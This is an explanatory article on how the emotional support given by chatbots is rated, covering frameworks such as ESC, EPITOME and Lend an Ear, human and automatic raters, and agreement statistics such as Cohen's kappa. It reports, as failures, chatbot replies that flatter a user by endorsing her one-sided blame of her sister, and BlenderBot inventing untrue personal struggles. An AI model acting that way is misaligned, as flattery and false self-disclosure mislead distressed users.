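# Measuring the emotional support quality of chatbots: criteria, human ratings and automatic scores

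## Emotional support in text and how ratings of it are compared

Emotional support is communication meant to reduce a person's distress and help them understand and cope with its cause. Friends, relatives and helpline volunteers give it, and many people now also seek it from chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in text. Most current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to write by training on very large amounts of text. Researchers usually measure the quality of this support by having people or other programs score the replies. How useful a score is depends on the criteria the scorer used and on whether a second scorer would give the same score.

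### Support, empathy and therapy

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines this kind of help as a task for chatbots. A person arrives with a negative emotion, whose intensity ranges from 1 to 5, and a problem that the supporter does not yet know about. The conversation succeeds if the intensity is lower at the end. The paper also gives a more concrete test, which is whether the supporter has identified the problem, comforted the person and offered some way of dealing with it. A conversation can pass the first test and fail the second, since flattery may improve a person's mood without addressing the problem.

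In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot at one in the morning that she missed her sister's wedding for work and that her sister has stopped answering her messages. She thinks her sister is punishing her for something she couldn't help. She feels sick about it and can't sleep.

A program built only for emotion recognition would return only a label for the woman's message, perhaps "sadness, strong". A sympathetic reply might say, "That sounds awful. You love your sister, and the silence must hurt." This shows expressed empathy, meaning understanding and concern that a reader can see in the text. A fuller reply would open the same way, ask what the sisters last said to each other, and later suggest a short apology without excuses. A reply that sides with her would say, "You had no choice. She is being cruel, and she owes you an apology." That may also feel warm, but because of endorsement,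 which is agreement with the woman's account of who is to blame; a supporter can accept that she is hurt without agreeing that her sister is cruel.

Liu and colleagues treat empathetic responding as one necessary component of support, alongside exploring the problem and helping the person cope with it. Only the fuller reply does all three. Much of the earlier engineering aimed to do less. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After ChatGPT*, reviewed 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024 and found that early systems were mostly specialised models for narrow tasks such as recognising emotions or generating an empathetic response.

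Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary, however. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) list "emotional support" as another name for empathic communication, whereas another research group treats one as part of the other. Kumar and colleagues set aside empathy as a trait, a person's capacity to understand what others feel, and judge only how the words might make someone feel. This lets them score a machine's reply without first deciding whether a machine can feel anything.

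Emotional support is distinct from professional therapy. Liu and colleagues modelled their task on the support that peers, friends and family give each other, and simplified a counselling theory to fit. They replaced the theory's insight stage, in which the helper reinterprets the person's behaviour and feelings, with comforting, because they considered reinterpretation difficult and risky for supporters without much experience. They also dropped the skill of "challenging", or pointing out irrational beliefs that the person does not notice or does not want to change. A therapist might spend several sessions on whether the woman often reads silence as punishment, and would want to know how long she has been sleeping badly. A chatbot can score well on emotional support without being able to do any of this.

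### Criterion, rater and way of scoring

Every measurement of support combines a criterion, a rater and a way of scoring. Changing any of them produces a different measurement, even if the published name stays the same. For example, Kumar and colleagues collected rating questions from four published or new frameworks, and three of those questions measure "understanding" in different ways. In one, raters judge whether the reply communicates an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings, on a 3-point scale. In another, they judge how far reading the reply would make the person feel understood, on a 7-point scale. In a third, they judge how far the supporter used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding, on a 5-point scale. The sympathetic reply to the woman might score well on the 7-point question and poorly on the one about paraphrasing, since it repeats almost nothing she wrote.

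The rater may be the help-seeker, the only person who can report feeling better. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues collected, help-seekers rated the supporter's messages from one to five stars after every two new messages, and rated the intensity of their own emotion before and after the chat. More often the rater is a crowdworker, someone without professional training in support whom researchers hire online to score other people's conversations. Clinicians have professional knowledge of distress and risk, but there are fewer of them and their time costs more. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, note that trained experts agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, and that neither group is necessarily a system's intended audience.

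Two kinds of program can rate replies. A text formula calculates a number from a reply's wording, typically from how closely it matches a reply that a person wrote earlier. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare replies using a written list of criteria.

### Scoring one reply or choosing between two

The most common way of scoring is the Likert scale, on which the rater gives each reply a number, usually from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The numbers are easy to average and give some indication of absolute quality, so a mean of 1.4 is bad whatever the other chatbots scored. However, each rater has to apply their own standard consistently from one reply to the next. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research that found people less reliable at rating things on an absolute scale than at telling two things apart. They add that raters have different biases,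 that standards drift over time, and that the first system a rater sees can affect the scores they give the rest.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two replies and picks the better one. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) favours this method because the rater considers only those two replies and does not have to keep a standard steady across hundreds of items. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared pairwise comparison with scoring from 1 to 5, using expert judgements of aesthetic quality. Under scoring, one rater's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Each rater's ordering correlated with the group's at 0.71 to 0.87 under scoring and at 0.78 to 0.92 under pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison therefore had a modest advantage, which may not carry over from aesthetic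 judgements to judgements of support.

Pairwise comparison takes many judgements, since 16 chatbots make 120 possible pairs. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares the replies of 16 language models with each other and with human replies, needed 42,000 comparisons over 300 unfinished support conversations. One way to reduce the number of judgements is to have raters rank all the replies at once, as *Empathy-R1* (2025) did with 20 members of the public. Another is to turn wins and losses into a running score. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) did this with the Elo system from chess. An LLM judge read two conversations and chose the one that would make the help-seeker feel more heard. Every conversation started at 1,000 points, and each comparison moved at most 32 points from the loser to the winner. When two conversations have equal scores,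 16 points move. More points move when the lower-scored conversation wins than when the higher-scored one does.

Winning a comparison doesn't show how good a reply is, though. A reply that takes the user's side may beat a rude one and still be poor support. Forcing a choice can also let a trivial difference decide the result. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested AI judges of recorded speech by adding a second of silence to each end of a clip. One judge's individual scores barely changed, but in direct comparisons its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069. A cue such as length could plausibly have the same effect in text.

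### One reply or a whole conversation

Raters can also score each reply as it comes or judge the conversation once it is over. "That sounds awful" is a decent first response to the woman but a fault the fourth time, and a rater who sees one reply at a time against a fixed history cannot notice the repetition. A rater who judges only at the end sees it but has to give one overall impression, and Smith and colleagues cite evidence that the beginning and end of a sequence weigh more than the middle.

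They tested five combinations of these methods on general conversation, with crowdworkers playing a character and each side writing six messages. No method was best in every case. In one version, the worker chose between two candidate replies at every step, and the chosen reply became part of the conversation. This worked well when two chatbots differed clearly in how appropriate their replies were. Comparing whole conversations worked better when differences emerged only over several turns. Rating one chatbot at a time was good at distinguishing similar models that differed slightly in quality. The case for reading whole conversations is probably stronger for emotional support than for small talk, because exploring a problem takes time. Liu and colleagues, for example, discarded conversations of fewer than 16 messages.

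### How much two raters agree

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same scores to the same material. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters coincide. Some of that would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa tries to remove the luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement. Pe is the proportion expected if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

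Suppose two raters mark 100 chatbot replies as harmful or fine.

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rater A: fine | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 replies, so Po is 0.92. Each calls 6% of replies harmful. By chance they would both say "harmful" 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the time and both say "fine" 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the time, which makes Pe 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

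The low figure is more informative. At least one rater flagged 10 replies, but they agreed on only 2 of those. Each would report that 6% of the chatbot's replies are harmful, and the matching rates would look reassuring even though the raters mostly flagged different replies. A third rater who marked everything "fine" without reading would agree with either of them 94% of the time, more than they agree with each other, but would have a kappa of 0. When harmful replies are rare, percentage agreement mostly reflects how rare they are.

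The same thing happens in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 88% of them, but had a kappa of 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the data so that both verdicts were about equally common, while keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. In a more extreme case, from a check of 200 items in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, one rater accepted every item and another accepted 199, which gave a kappa of 0.

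*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the objection that kappa understates agreement. Raters may call most cases fine because most cases are fine, but kappa treats this agreement as chance. Its model of chance is also unrealistic because it assumes that raters always guess. The objection is fair, but the raters in the example still agree poorly on "harmful" cases. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for each category separately, which requires no assumptions about guessing. Agreement on "harmful" is twice the number of cases both raters called harmful, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of disagreements: 4 / (4 + 8), or 33%. Agreement on "fine" is 96%.

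On a 1-to-5 scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the quadratic version, scores i and j on a scale with k points earn the weight

w(i, j) = 1 − (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

On five points the credit is 1 for identical scores, then 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 and 0 as the gap widens. The statistic has the same form as before:

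κw = (Ow − Ew) / (1 − Ew)

where Ow is the average credit the raters earned and Ew the average they would earn by chance. The choice of weights matters. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, recalculated one radiologist's ratings of tumours and got 0.57 without weights, 0.67 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic ones. For another set of ratings the figures went down instead, from 0.22 to 0.18. A kappa with no statement of its weights is hard to compare with anything.

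Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with labels as well as scores. This makes alpha suitable for crowdsourced data, such as one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used, in which between 2 and 11 crowdworkers rated each conversation. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In *K-Alpha Calculator*, Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) repeat the usual advice that 0.80 is satisfactory and anything under 0.67 is poor. Rare categories are a problem for alpha too, and its value for the 100 replies is also about 0.29.

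The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters or error. An ICC of 0.5 means that half the variation comes from the replies. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) call values below 0.5 poor, up to 0.75 moderate, up to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. They also warn that a low ICC can mean the items were too much alike, which may happen when every chatbot in a study writes polished, sympathetic prose.

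Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain how to choose among the several forms of the ICC in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, an ICC for agreement counts the difference as error, while an ICC for consistency ignores it. An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of several. When the single-rater ICC is 0.5, the average of four raters has an ICC of 0.8, so the label changes from "moderate" to "good" even though any two raters agree no better than before.

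### Agreement on the wrong thing

Reliability is how closely raters agree with each other, and validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. Low reliability limits validity because noisy ratings cannot correlate strongly with anything else. In classical test theory, a score with a reliability of 0.36 cannot correlate above 0.6 with any other measure. High reliability does not guarantee validity, however. A program that counts the words in a reply gives the same result every time, but it measures length rather than support.

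People can make a subtler version of this mistake. Kumar and colleagues found that, for eight of the nine questions in one framework, experts' answers to the other questions predicted at least 90% of the variation in their answers. These eight included whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated or accepted. The experts agreed fairly well on most of these questions, but they may have been agreeing on one general impression of the reply rather than on separate qualities.

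Ratings can also miss the quality that matters most. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) asked lay raters to look for endorsement in replies to people in distress. Their majority vote caught only 60% of the cases that both trained raters had marked, and their helpfulness ratings did not distinguish replies with endorsement from those without it. Raters like these could easily agree in rating the reply that sides with the user as very helpful.

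Trained raters' scores are not necessarily the right standard. Kumar and colleagues compared help-seekers' own ratings of replies with those of experts and crowdworkers on six questions. Crowdworkers matched the help-seekers better than experts did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers and help-seekers may both be generous raters, which would make their scores similar even if they shared no insight. The woman's own answer about whether she felt understood still has an authority that no expert's has, but she may be the person least able to judge whether the reply left her with a fair view of her sister.

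## Criteria for good support from psychology and counselling

Most of the questions that raters answer about chatbots come from older research on how people comfort each other and how counsellors talk to clients. Researchers in both areas agree that a supporter should acknowledge what the person feels, but they disagree on whether the supporter should also give advice, share their own experiences, or try to change how the person sees the situation.

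### Person-centredness

In *The experience and effects of emotional support*, communication researcher Brant Burleson (2003) grades the quality of comforting messages by person-centredness, meaning how far they openly acknowledge the distressed person's feelings and point of view, spell them out, treat them as legitimate and put them in context. Messages low in person-centredness deny the feelings by criticising them or telling the person how to feel or act. Moderately person-centred messages recognise the feelings only implicitly, through sympathy, distraction or an explanation of events. Highly person-centred messages name the feelings and help the person work out why they have them.

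Burleson's 1984 version of the scale divides each level into three steps. In one test situation, the participant has to comfort a best friend who is the only one in the class without an invitation to a birthday party. Zdybel (2015), in *Emotional Support*, lists the steps with sample answers along these lines:

| Level | What the supporter does | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Condemns the feeling | You have no reason to feel that way. |
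| Low | Disputes that there is anything to feel bad about | It's only a party. |
| Low | Ignores the feeling | Be happy about the other parties you've been to. |
| Moderate | Diverts attention | I'll invite you to mine. |
| Moderate | Acknowledges the feeling without exploring it | I'm sorry you feel bad. |
| Moderate | Explains the event without discussing feelings | Maybe the invitation got lost. |
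| High | Names the feeling but not its source | I know you feel bad about missing it, but lots of people like you. |
| High | Names the feeling and explains it | I'm sorry. Being left out is no fun. |
| High | Puts the feeling in a wider context | I've been left out too, and it hurts. Maybe her parents limited the numbers. |

On this scale, telling someone what to do is typical of the low level, but a supporter at the high level may suggest ways of coping if they also explain the feeling.

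People's judgements follow the scale closely. When Burleson and Adrianne Kunkel asked participants to rate 27 comforting messages, person-centredness explained about 80% of the variation in how sensitive and effective the messages seemed. But in another study that Burleson reviews, the figure was 74% for European Americans, 45% for Asian Americans and 32% for African Americans. Chinese and American participants both preferred highly person-centred messages, but the Chinese participants were less critical of the low ones. They also considered solving the problem more important than managing the emotion, while the Americans put the emotion first. These Chinese participants were students at an American university, and Burleson suspects that they were more individualistic than most people in China, so the difference between people in China and Americans may be larger. A rubric built on person-centredness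 probably suits some help-seekers better than others.

The scale also fits single messages better than conversations. *Mapping the terrain of person-centered supportive conversations* coded every utterance in 223 conversations in which a trained listener gave comfort with a low, moderate or high level of person-centredness. Even in the highly person-centred conversations, only 24% of turns were highly person-centred. Good listeners presumably spend many of their turns asking what happened next or letting the person talk, and a rater who scored each turn separately would give those turns low scores. The study also found that turn-by-turn codes and overall ratings predicted outcomes differently.

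### Hill's stages and the ESC strategies

Clara Hill's helping skills theory covers the course of a whole conversation. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the helper first helps the person identify the problem (exploration), then understand themselves better (insight), and then decide what to do (action). The woman whose sister has stopped answering her messages might describe the missed wedding, notice that she tends to take silence as punishment, and decide to write an apology.

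Liu and colleagues adapted the Emotional Support Conversation (ESC) framework from this theory, replacing insight with comforting. The framework has seven named strategies and a category for everything else. The table applies them to the woman's case and gives their share of supporters' messages in ESConv, a set of 1,053 conversations that Liu and colleagues collected.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Invented example | Share |
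|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem, preferably with open questions | "What did she say when you told her?" | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Repeats the person's account more concisely | "So you missed the wedding, and now she won't answer." | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Describes what the person feels | "You sound hurt, and guilty as well." | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | "My brother once ignored me for a month." | 9.4% |
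| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to strengths and encourages | "You care about her, and you can get through this." | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without giving orders | "Could you write her a letter?" | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources | "Some mediators work with families." | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries or helps in another way | "I'm glad you wrote." | 18.1% |

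Supporters do not have to go through the stages in order. In ESConv, they asked most of their questions early, made more of their suggestions later, and comforted people throughout.

Liu and colleagues compared chatbots by having people talk to two of them and choose which was more fluent, which explored their situation in more depth, which comforted them more skilfully and which gave more helpful suggestions. The questions about exploring, comforting and suggesting match the framework's three stages. No question covers insight, so a chatbot that helped the woman see her sister's silence differently would be rated higher for it only if she found this comforting or considered it a useful suggestion.

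### The three mechanisms of EPITOME

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed EPITOME, a framework for rating empathy in replies on online peer-support forums. They worked with clinical psychologists to adapt scales from face-to-face settings, where a warm voice can convey what a written reply has to put into words. Raters score each reply 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three mechanisms. The examples all respond to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

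- **Emotional reactions** express warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak, while "I feel really sad for you" is strong because it names the supporter's emotion.
- **Interpretations** communicate an understanding of what the person is feeling or going through. "I understand how you feel" is weak, and "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- **Explorations** try to find out about feelings and experiences that the person has not mentioned. "What happened?" is weak because anyone could ask it about anything. "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

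Suppose a supporter answers the woman, "I'm so sorry. Her silence must hurt. What happened?" The first sentence would probably score 2 for emotional reactions, and the second 2 for interpretations because it names a feeling she might have. The question scores only 1 for explorations, for a total of 5 out of 6. Asking "Are you afraid she won't forgive you?" instead would raise the total to 6. "Write her a short apology" scores 0 on all three mechanisms, as would an insult.

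These totals are high by human standards. Sharma and colleagues trained a model on the human ratings and applied it to 235,000 interactions on TalkLife, a peer-support network, where the average total was 1.09. A chatbot could therefore score higher than most human peers by including the same kind of three sentences in every reply.

EPITOME also never deducts points. The reply "You must be furious. She is being cruel" would score 2 for interpretations and lose no points for judging the sister. EPITOME measures only expressed empathy, which, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, may differ from what the help-seeker perceives. They chose to measure expressed empathy partly because asking people in distress to rate their supporters carries ethical risks.

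### Lend an Ear and its list of faults

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of supplying them. Counsellors use it for problems such as heavy drinking, where people tend to resist being told what to do. Kumar and colleagues drew on it for their Lend an Ear framework, along with research on empathic listening and on how doctors talk to patients.

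Raters answer six questions on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Three measure how far the supporter validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to elaborate, and used paraphrasing to show understanding. The other three cover faults: giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing the person's emotions.

Scoring faults separately can catch problems in well-meant replies. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a 52-year-old has just lost their job and is frightened, and the supporter replies that 52 is still young. Kumar and colleagues instructed LLM judges to treat this as minimising the fear. In a real conversation, a supporter remarked that everyone wishes things were different. The experts marked this as dismissive because it turned the person's own trouble into something that happens to everyone. Under EPITOME, by contrast, a reassurance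 like "Everything will be fine" earns a point.

The frameworks also differ on whether supporters should talk about themselves. The ESC framework recommends it as one of its strategies, and under EPITOME "I also have anxiety attacks" can count as a strong interpretation. In Lend an Ear it is a fault once it moves the conversation away from the help-seeker. These rules are compatible if the supporter keeps the story short and returns to the other person. In an example from Liu and colleagues, BlenderBot, an older chatbot with no training on ESConv, failed to do this. It was talking to a person worried about a friend's drinking, and by the end it was describing its own difficulties in making friends in the city. A chatbot has no such difficulties, so its self-disclosures are also untrue.

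### The criteria side by side

More recent lists of criteria are longer. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced counsellors played difficult help-seekers in conversations with Chinese support systems and then described what had gone wrong. They complained of generic phrasing, missed signs of danger, excessive agreement, and brief sympathy followed by premature advice. In response, Yang and colleagues added four criteria to ten that another group had proposed.

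| Criterion | ESC questions | EPITOME | Lend an Ear | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Only as part of comforting | Emotional reactions, interpretations | Validating emotions, demonstrating understanding | Empathy, deep emotional understanding |
| Identifying the problem | Exploring the situation in depth | Explorations | Encouraging elaboration | Guided exploration |
| Comfort | Skill in comforting | Emotional reactions, in part | Validating emotions; dismissing them is a fault | Mood improvement, balanced emotional support |
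| Suggestion quality | A merit | Advice alone scores 0 | Unsolicited advice is a fault | Problem resolution; exploration should come before advice |
| Fluency | Asked directly | Not scored | Not scored | No separate score |
| Safety | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Safety |
| Personal fit | Not scored separately | Specific replies usually outscore generic ones | Paraphrasing; turning to oneself is a fault | Adaptive strategy, authentic and grounded support |

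Fluency was a useful criterion when chatbots often wrote badly. In 2021, participants in 100 comparisons preferred the fluency of the chatbot that Liu and colleagues had trained on ESConv to that of BlenderBot without this training, by 71 to 24. Older systems were typically rated on empathy, relevance and fluency, but Lee and colleagues found that the concerns about language models are mostly about safety and reliability. If nearly all replies are easy to read, nearly all get a 4 or a 5, and the remaining differences may reflect the rater's taste more than the chatbot's ability. Even on conversations between people, the three experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed poorly about fluency (median weighted kappa 0.28). A fluent reply can still contain nothing that applies to this woman and her sister, and the counsellors' complaints about repetitive, template-like replies suggest that personal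 fit now distinguishes systems better than fluency does.

Safety also needs separate treatment because the counsellors found that systems sometimes mistook veiled signs of risk for ordinary sadness or a casual goodbye. A warm, fluent and specific reply to such a message might score well on every other criterion, and averaging the scores would hide the failure. It makes more sense to treat safety as a condition a reply must meet before its other scores count.

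### When advice is a merit and when it is a fault

The most serious conflict in the table concerns advice. Suppose a chatbot first replies that the woman should send her sister flowers. She might choose it as the more helpful chatbot on the ESC question about suggestions, but a rater using Lend an Ear would mark it down for giving that advice, however good the idea was.

Liu and colleagues argue that advice should count as a merit because comfort alone may not improve a person's emotional state if nothing prompts them to act. However, *Unasked-for support and unsolicited advice* found that adults of all ages considered unrequested support more unpleasant than pleasant, mainly because it implied that they were incompetent. *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions* adds that unsolicited advice can also harm the relationship.

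The stage of the conversation explains much of the conflict. In *When Should Advice Be Given?* (Feng, 2014), 572 people in the United States and 540 in China read a scenario in which a friend gave them advice. Both groups judged the advice to be better, and said they were more likely to follow it, when the friend first offered emotional support, then asked about the problem, and then gave the advice. Results from real conversations are consistent with this. In *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation* (MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues, 2017), 228 people discussed a current problem with a friend. The quality of the friend's emotional support affected how polite the advice seemed and what people thought of its content, which in turn affected how they responded to it.

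Timing matters for chatbots too. Liu and colleagues compared a chatbot that chose strategies to suit the conversation with one that used them in their usual proportions but at random moments. Participants found the first chatbot's suggestions more helpful in 48 conversations and the second chatbot's in 27.

The two frameworks also come from different settings. Lend an Ear was built around four-minute conversations in which the supporter's task was to listen to a problem at work, while ESConv chats averaged 22.6 minutes. Advice given within four minutes almost always comes before the supporter understands the problem, so it is reasonable to count it as a fault. After twenty minutes, a supporter who still hasn't suggested anything the person could do may be withholding help the person needs.

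Good support also depends on whether the person wants advice. If the woman asks, "What should I do?", another reflection of her feelings would evade the question. Lend an Ear would neither penalise a suggestion at that point nor reward a good one. If she doesn't ask, she may still want ideas, so Kumar and colleagues recommend asking whether she would like suggestions or just needs someone to listen. This takes one sentence in a chat, and it lets a rater see whether any advice that follows was solicited.

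The LLM judges are instructed to fault a supporter who suggests a therapist to an overwhelmed person who has not asked for solutions. That seems right for someone who is tired of work, but danger is an exception, because a person who hints at suicide may need to hear about professional help even if they have not asked.

Once advice is appropriate, its quality can be judged separately. In *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, Feng's dissertation, Chinese and American students found advice more effective when the friend explained why it would work and how it could be done, admitted its limitations, and put it politely. The advice "Send flowers" includes none of this. A better reply would suggest a short letter, explain that the woman could write it tonight and her sister could read it when she is ready, and admit that it might not get an answer.

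### Accepting a feeling without accepting the explanation

The ESC framework, EPITOME and Lend an Ear all reward supporters for recognising feelings. None of them has a question about endorsement, so a reply that takes sides can score well.

The woman is in the best position to know how she feels. But the supporter has heard only one side and cannot be sure of her sister's motives, since the sister may be ill, embarrassed or waiting for an apology. Zdybel makes the same distinction when she notes that a feeling is real even if the reasoning behind it is mistaken.

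Burleson's definition blurs the distinction somewhat, because it asks supporters to legitimise the person's perspective as well as their feelings. His example of the highest step is clearer. The supporter accepts that being left out hurts, then suggests that the host may have wanted to invite the friend but had a guest limit set by their parents. This gives the friend an alternative to the explanation that caused much of the hurt. Offering such an alternative is close to the reinterpretation that Liu and colleagues removed from the ESC framework as too risky for untrained supporters.

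In theory, agreeing with a person could also make it harder to comfort them. According to a model by Burleson and Goldsmith, comforting messages work by helping a person appraise the situation differently. *How does the comforting process work?* tested this model with 258 people. If the model is right, telling the woman that her sister is cruel may please her while strengthening the appraisal that keeps her awake.

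Yang and colleagues turned this concern into a criterion called balanced emotional support. A supporter does well on it by validating the person's emotions without agreeing blindly, making absolute judgements or reinforcing one-sided interpretations. Applying it takes judgement, because sometimes the person's interpretation is correct. If the woman had written that her sister hit her, a carefully neutral reply would fail to support her. Small differences in wording can also matter. "Anyone would be hurt by that silence" accepts her feeling, while "You're right to be angry with her" comes close to judging the sister.

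## Ratings by crowdworkers and help-seekers in dialogue datasets

Researchers score criteria such as understanding and comfort by asking people questions, and the answers depend on who those people are and how the researchers prepared them. The raters differed across three datasets. For EmpatheticDialogues, crowdworkers rated replies in conversations they had not taken part in. For EPITOME, the raters were a small group of trained freelancers. For ESConv, help-seekers rated the support they had received.

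### Outside readers and three short questions

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 24,850 conversations between 810 crowdworkers in the United States. The workers took part in pairs. Each chose an emotion word and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. The pair then had two chats, one about each person's story. The listener saw neither the emotion word nor the written description and had to work out the feeling from the messages. The chats averaged 4.31 messages, so a typical listener replied about twice.

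Rashkin and colleagues used 32 emotion words and kept them almost equally common by steering workers towards those that few people had chosen. At least a dozen of the emotions are pleasant, including pride, gratitude and joy. In one example, a worker announces a promotion and the listener offers congratulations. A chatbot can therefore earn part of its empathy score by responding well to good news, which is useful in conversation but is not emotional support.

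A small group of people wrote much of the dataset. The median worker took part in 8 conversations, while the mean was 61. After roughly the first 10,000 conversations, Rashkin and colleagues limited the most active workers to 100 conversations each. They also checked random samples of these workers' conversations by hand.

To compare chatbots, they showed crowdworkers a chatbot's reply to a conversation from the dataset and asked about three qualities, each on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"):

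- **Empathy:** "did the responses show understanding of the feelings" of the person telling the story?
- **Relevance:** "did the responses seem appropriate to the conversation?" Did they stay on topic?
- **Fluency:** "could you understand the responses? Did the language seem accurate?"

Each chatbot received at least 100 ratings. The human listeners' replies averaged 4.19 for empathy, 4.55 for relevance and 4.68 for fluency. A chatbot with no training on the dataset averaged 2.31, 2.21 and 3.89, so it was much closer to people in fluency than in empathy. The best chatbot averaged 4.03 for empathy and 3.98 for relevance. Each average had a standard error of about 0.1, so two averages would need to differ by nearly 0.3 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. On this evidence, the best chatbot was indistinguishable from the human listeners in empathy, where it scored 0.16 lower, but clearly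 worse in relevance, where it scored 0.57 lower.

Crowdworkers can answer these questions in a minute without preparation, so the method is cheap. But each worker decides for themselves what counts as showing understanding, so one might rate "I'm so sorry to hear that" a 3 and another a 5.

### Trained raters who mark their evidence

Sharma and colleagues considered empathy too subtle for quick crowdwork. For EPITOME, they hired eight people through the freelancing website Upwork, where they could talk to the raters and correct their work. Each recruit read the full instructions and worked through ten examples in a program that explained why an answer was right or wrong. They then discussed the instructions and any unclear cases with the researchers in a phone call of up to an hour. After the call, each recruit rated 20 posts. The researchers checked every answer, stopped working with two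 recruits, and gave the others more feedback. Later they checked at least 20 more posts from each rater on at least two occasions.

The raters scored 10,143 replies, 7,062 from TalkLife and 3,081 from mental health forums on Reddit. They saw the help-seeker's post next to the reply and scored emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations one at a time, each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The instructions replaced these labels with more concrete choices. For emotional reactions, the rater chose whether the reply expressed no warmth or concern, only alluded to such feelings, or mentioned them explicitly. For interpretations, the rater first answered yes or no, then ticked what the reply contained, such as a guess about the person's feelings, a paraphrase or a description of a similar experience.

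Raters also highlighted the words on which they based each score, which Sharma and colleagues call the rationale. In the reply "That must be terrible! I'm here for you", the first sentence is the rationale for a strong interpretation. Highlighting can reveal disagreement even when scores match. For example, a second rater might also give this reply a 2 for interpretations but highlight "I'm here for you", which would show that the two raters understood the criterion differently.

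Cohen's kappa averaged 0.69 across all pairs of raters, with more than 50 shared posts for each pair. Sharma and colleagues compare this with values of about 0.60 for empathy ratings in face-to-face therapy. Training probably helped, but the task was also easier in some ways because raters judged one short written reply rather than a whole session.

The raters used the scale very differently across mechanisms. On TalkLife, only 178 of the 1,529 replies with any interpretation were rated weak, so the scale was nearly yes-or-no for that mechanism. Emotional reactions were mostly weak, with only 461 of 3,406 rated strong. A total score counts a strong rating as 2 for either mechanism, although strong interpretations were about three times as common as strong emotional reactions.

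Sharma and colleagues studied how help-seekers behaved instead of asking them for ratings. They trained a model on the human scores and applied it to TalkLife. Replies with strong empathy received 45% more likes from help-seekers than replies with none. Replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes than replies without any, but 47% more answers. This makes sense, since people tend to answer a question instead of liking it. A researcher who judged support by likes would therefore conclude that asking questions makes it worse.

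### Help-seekers who rate their own conversations

Liu and colleagues collected ESConv from pairs of crowdworkers, one acting as help-seeker and the other as supporter. Prospective supporters first had to pass a tutorial of eleven tasks, three on the stages of the ESC framework and eight on its strategy categories. Each task had a conversation excerpt and a quiz question. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 (7.8%) passed.

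In a survey before the chat, the help-seeker chose one of five problems and one of seven emotions, rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5, described the situation, and stated whether it was current or past. About three quarters of the conversations concerned a current problem.

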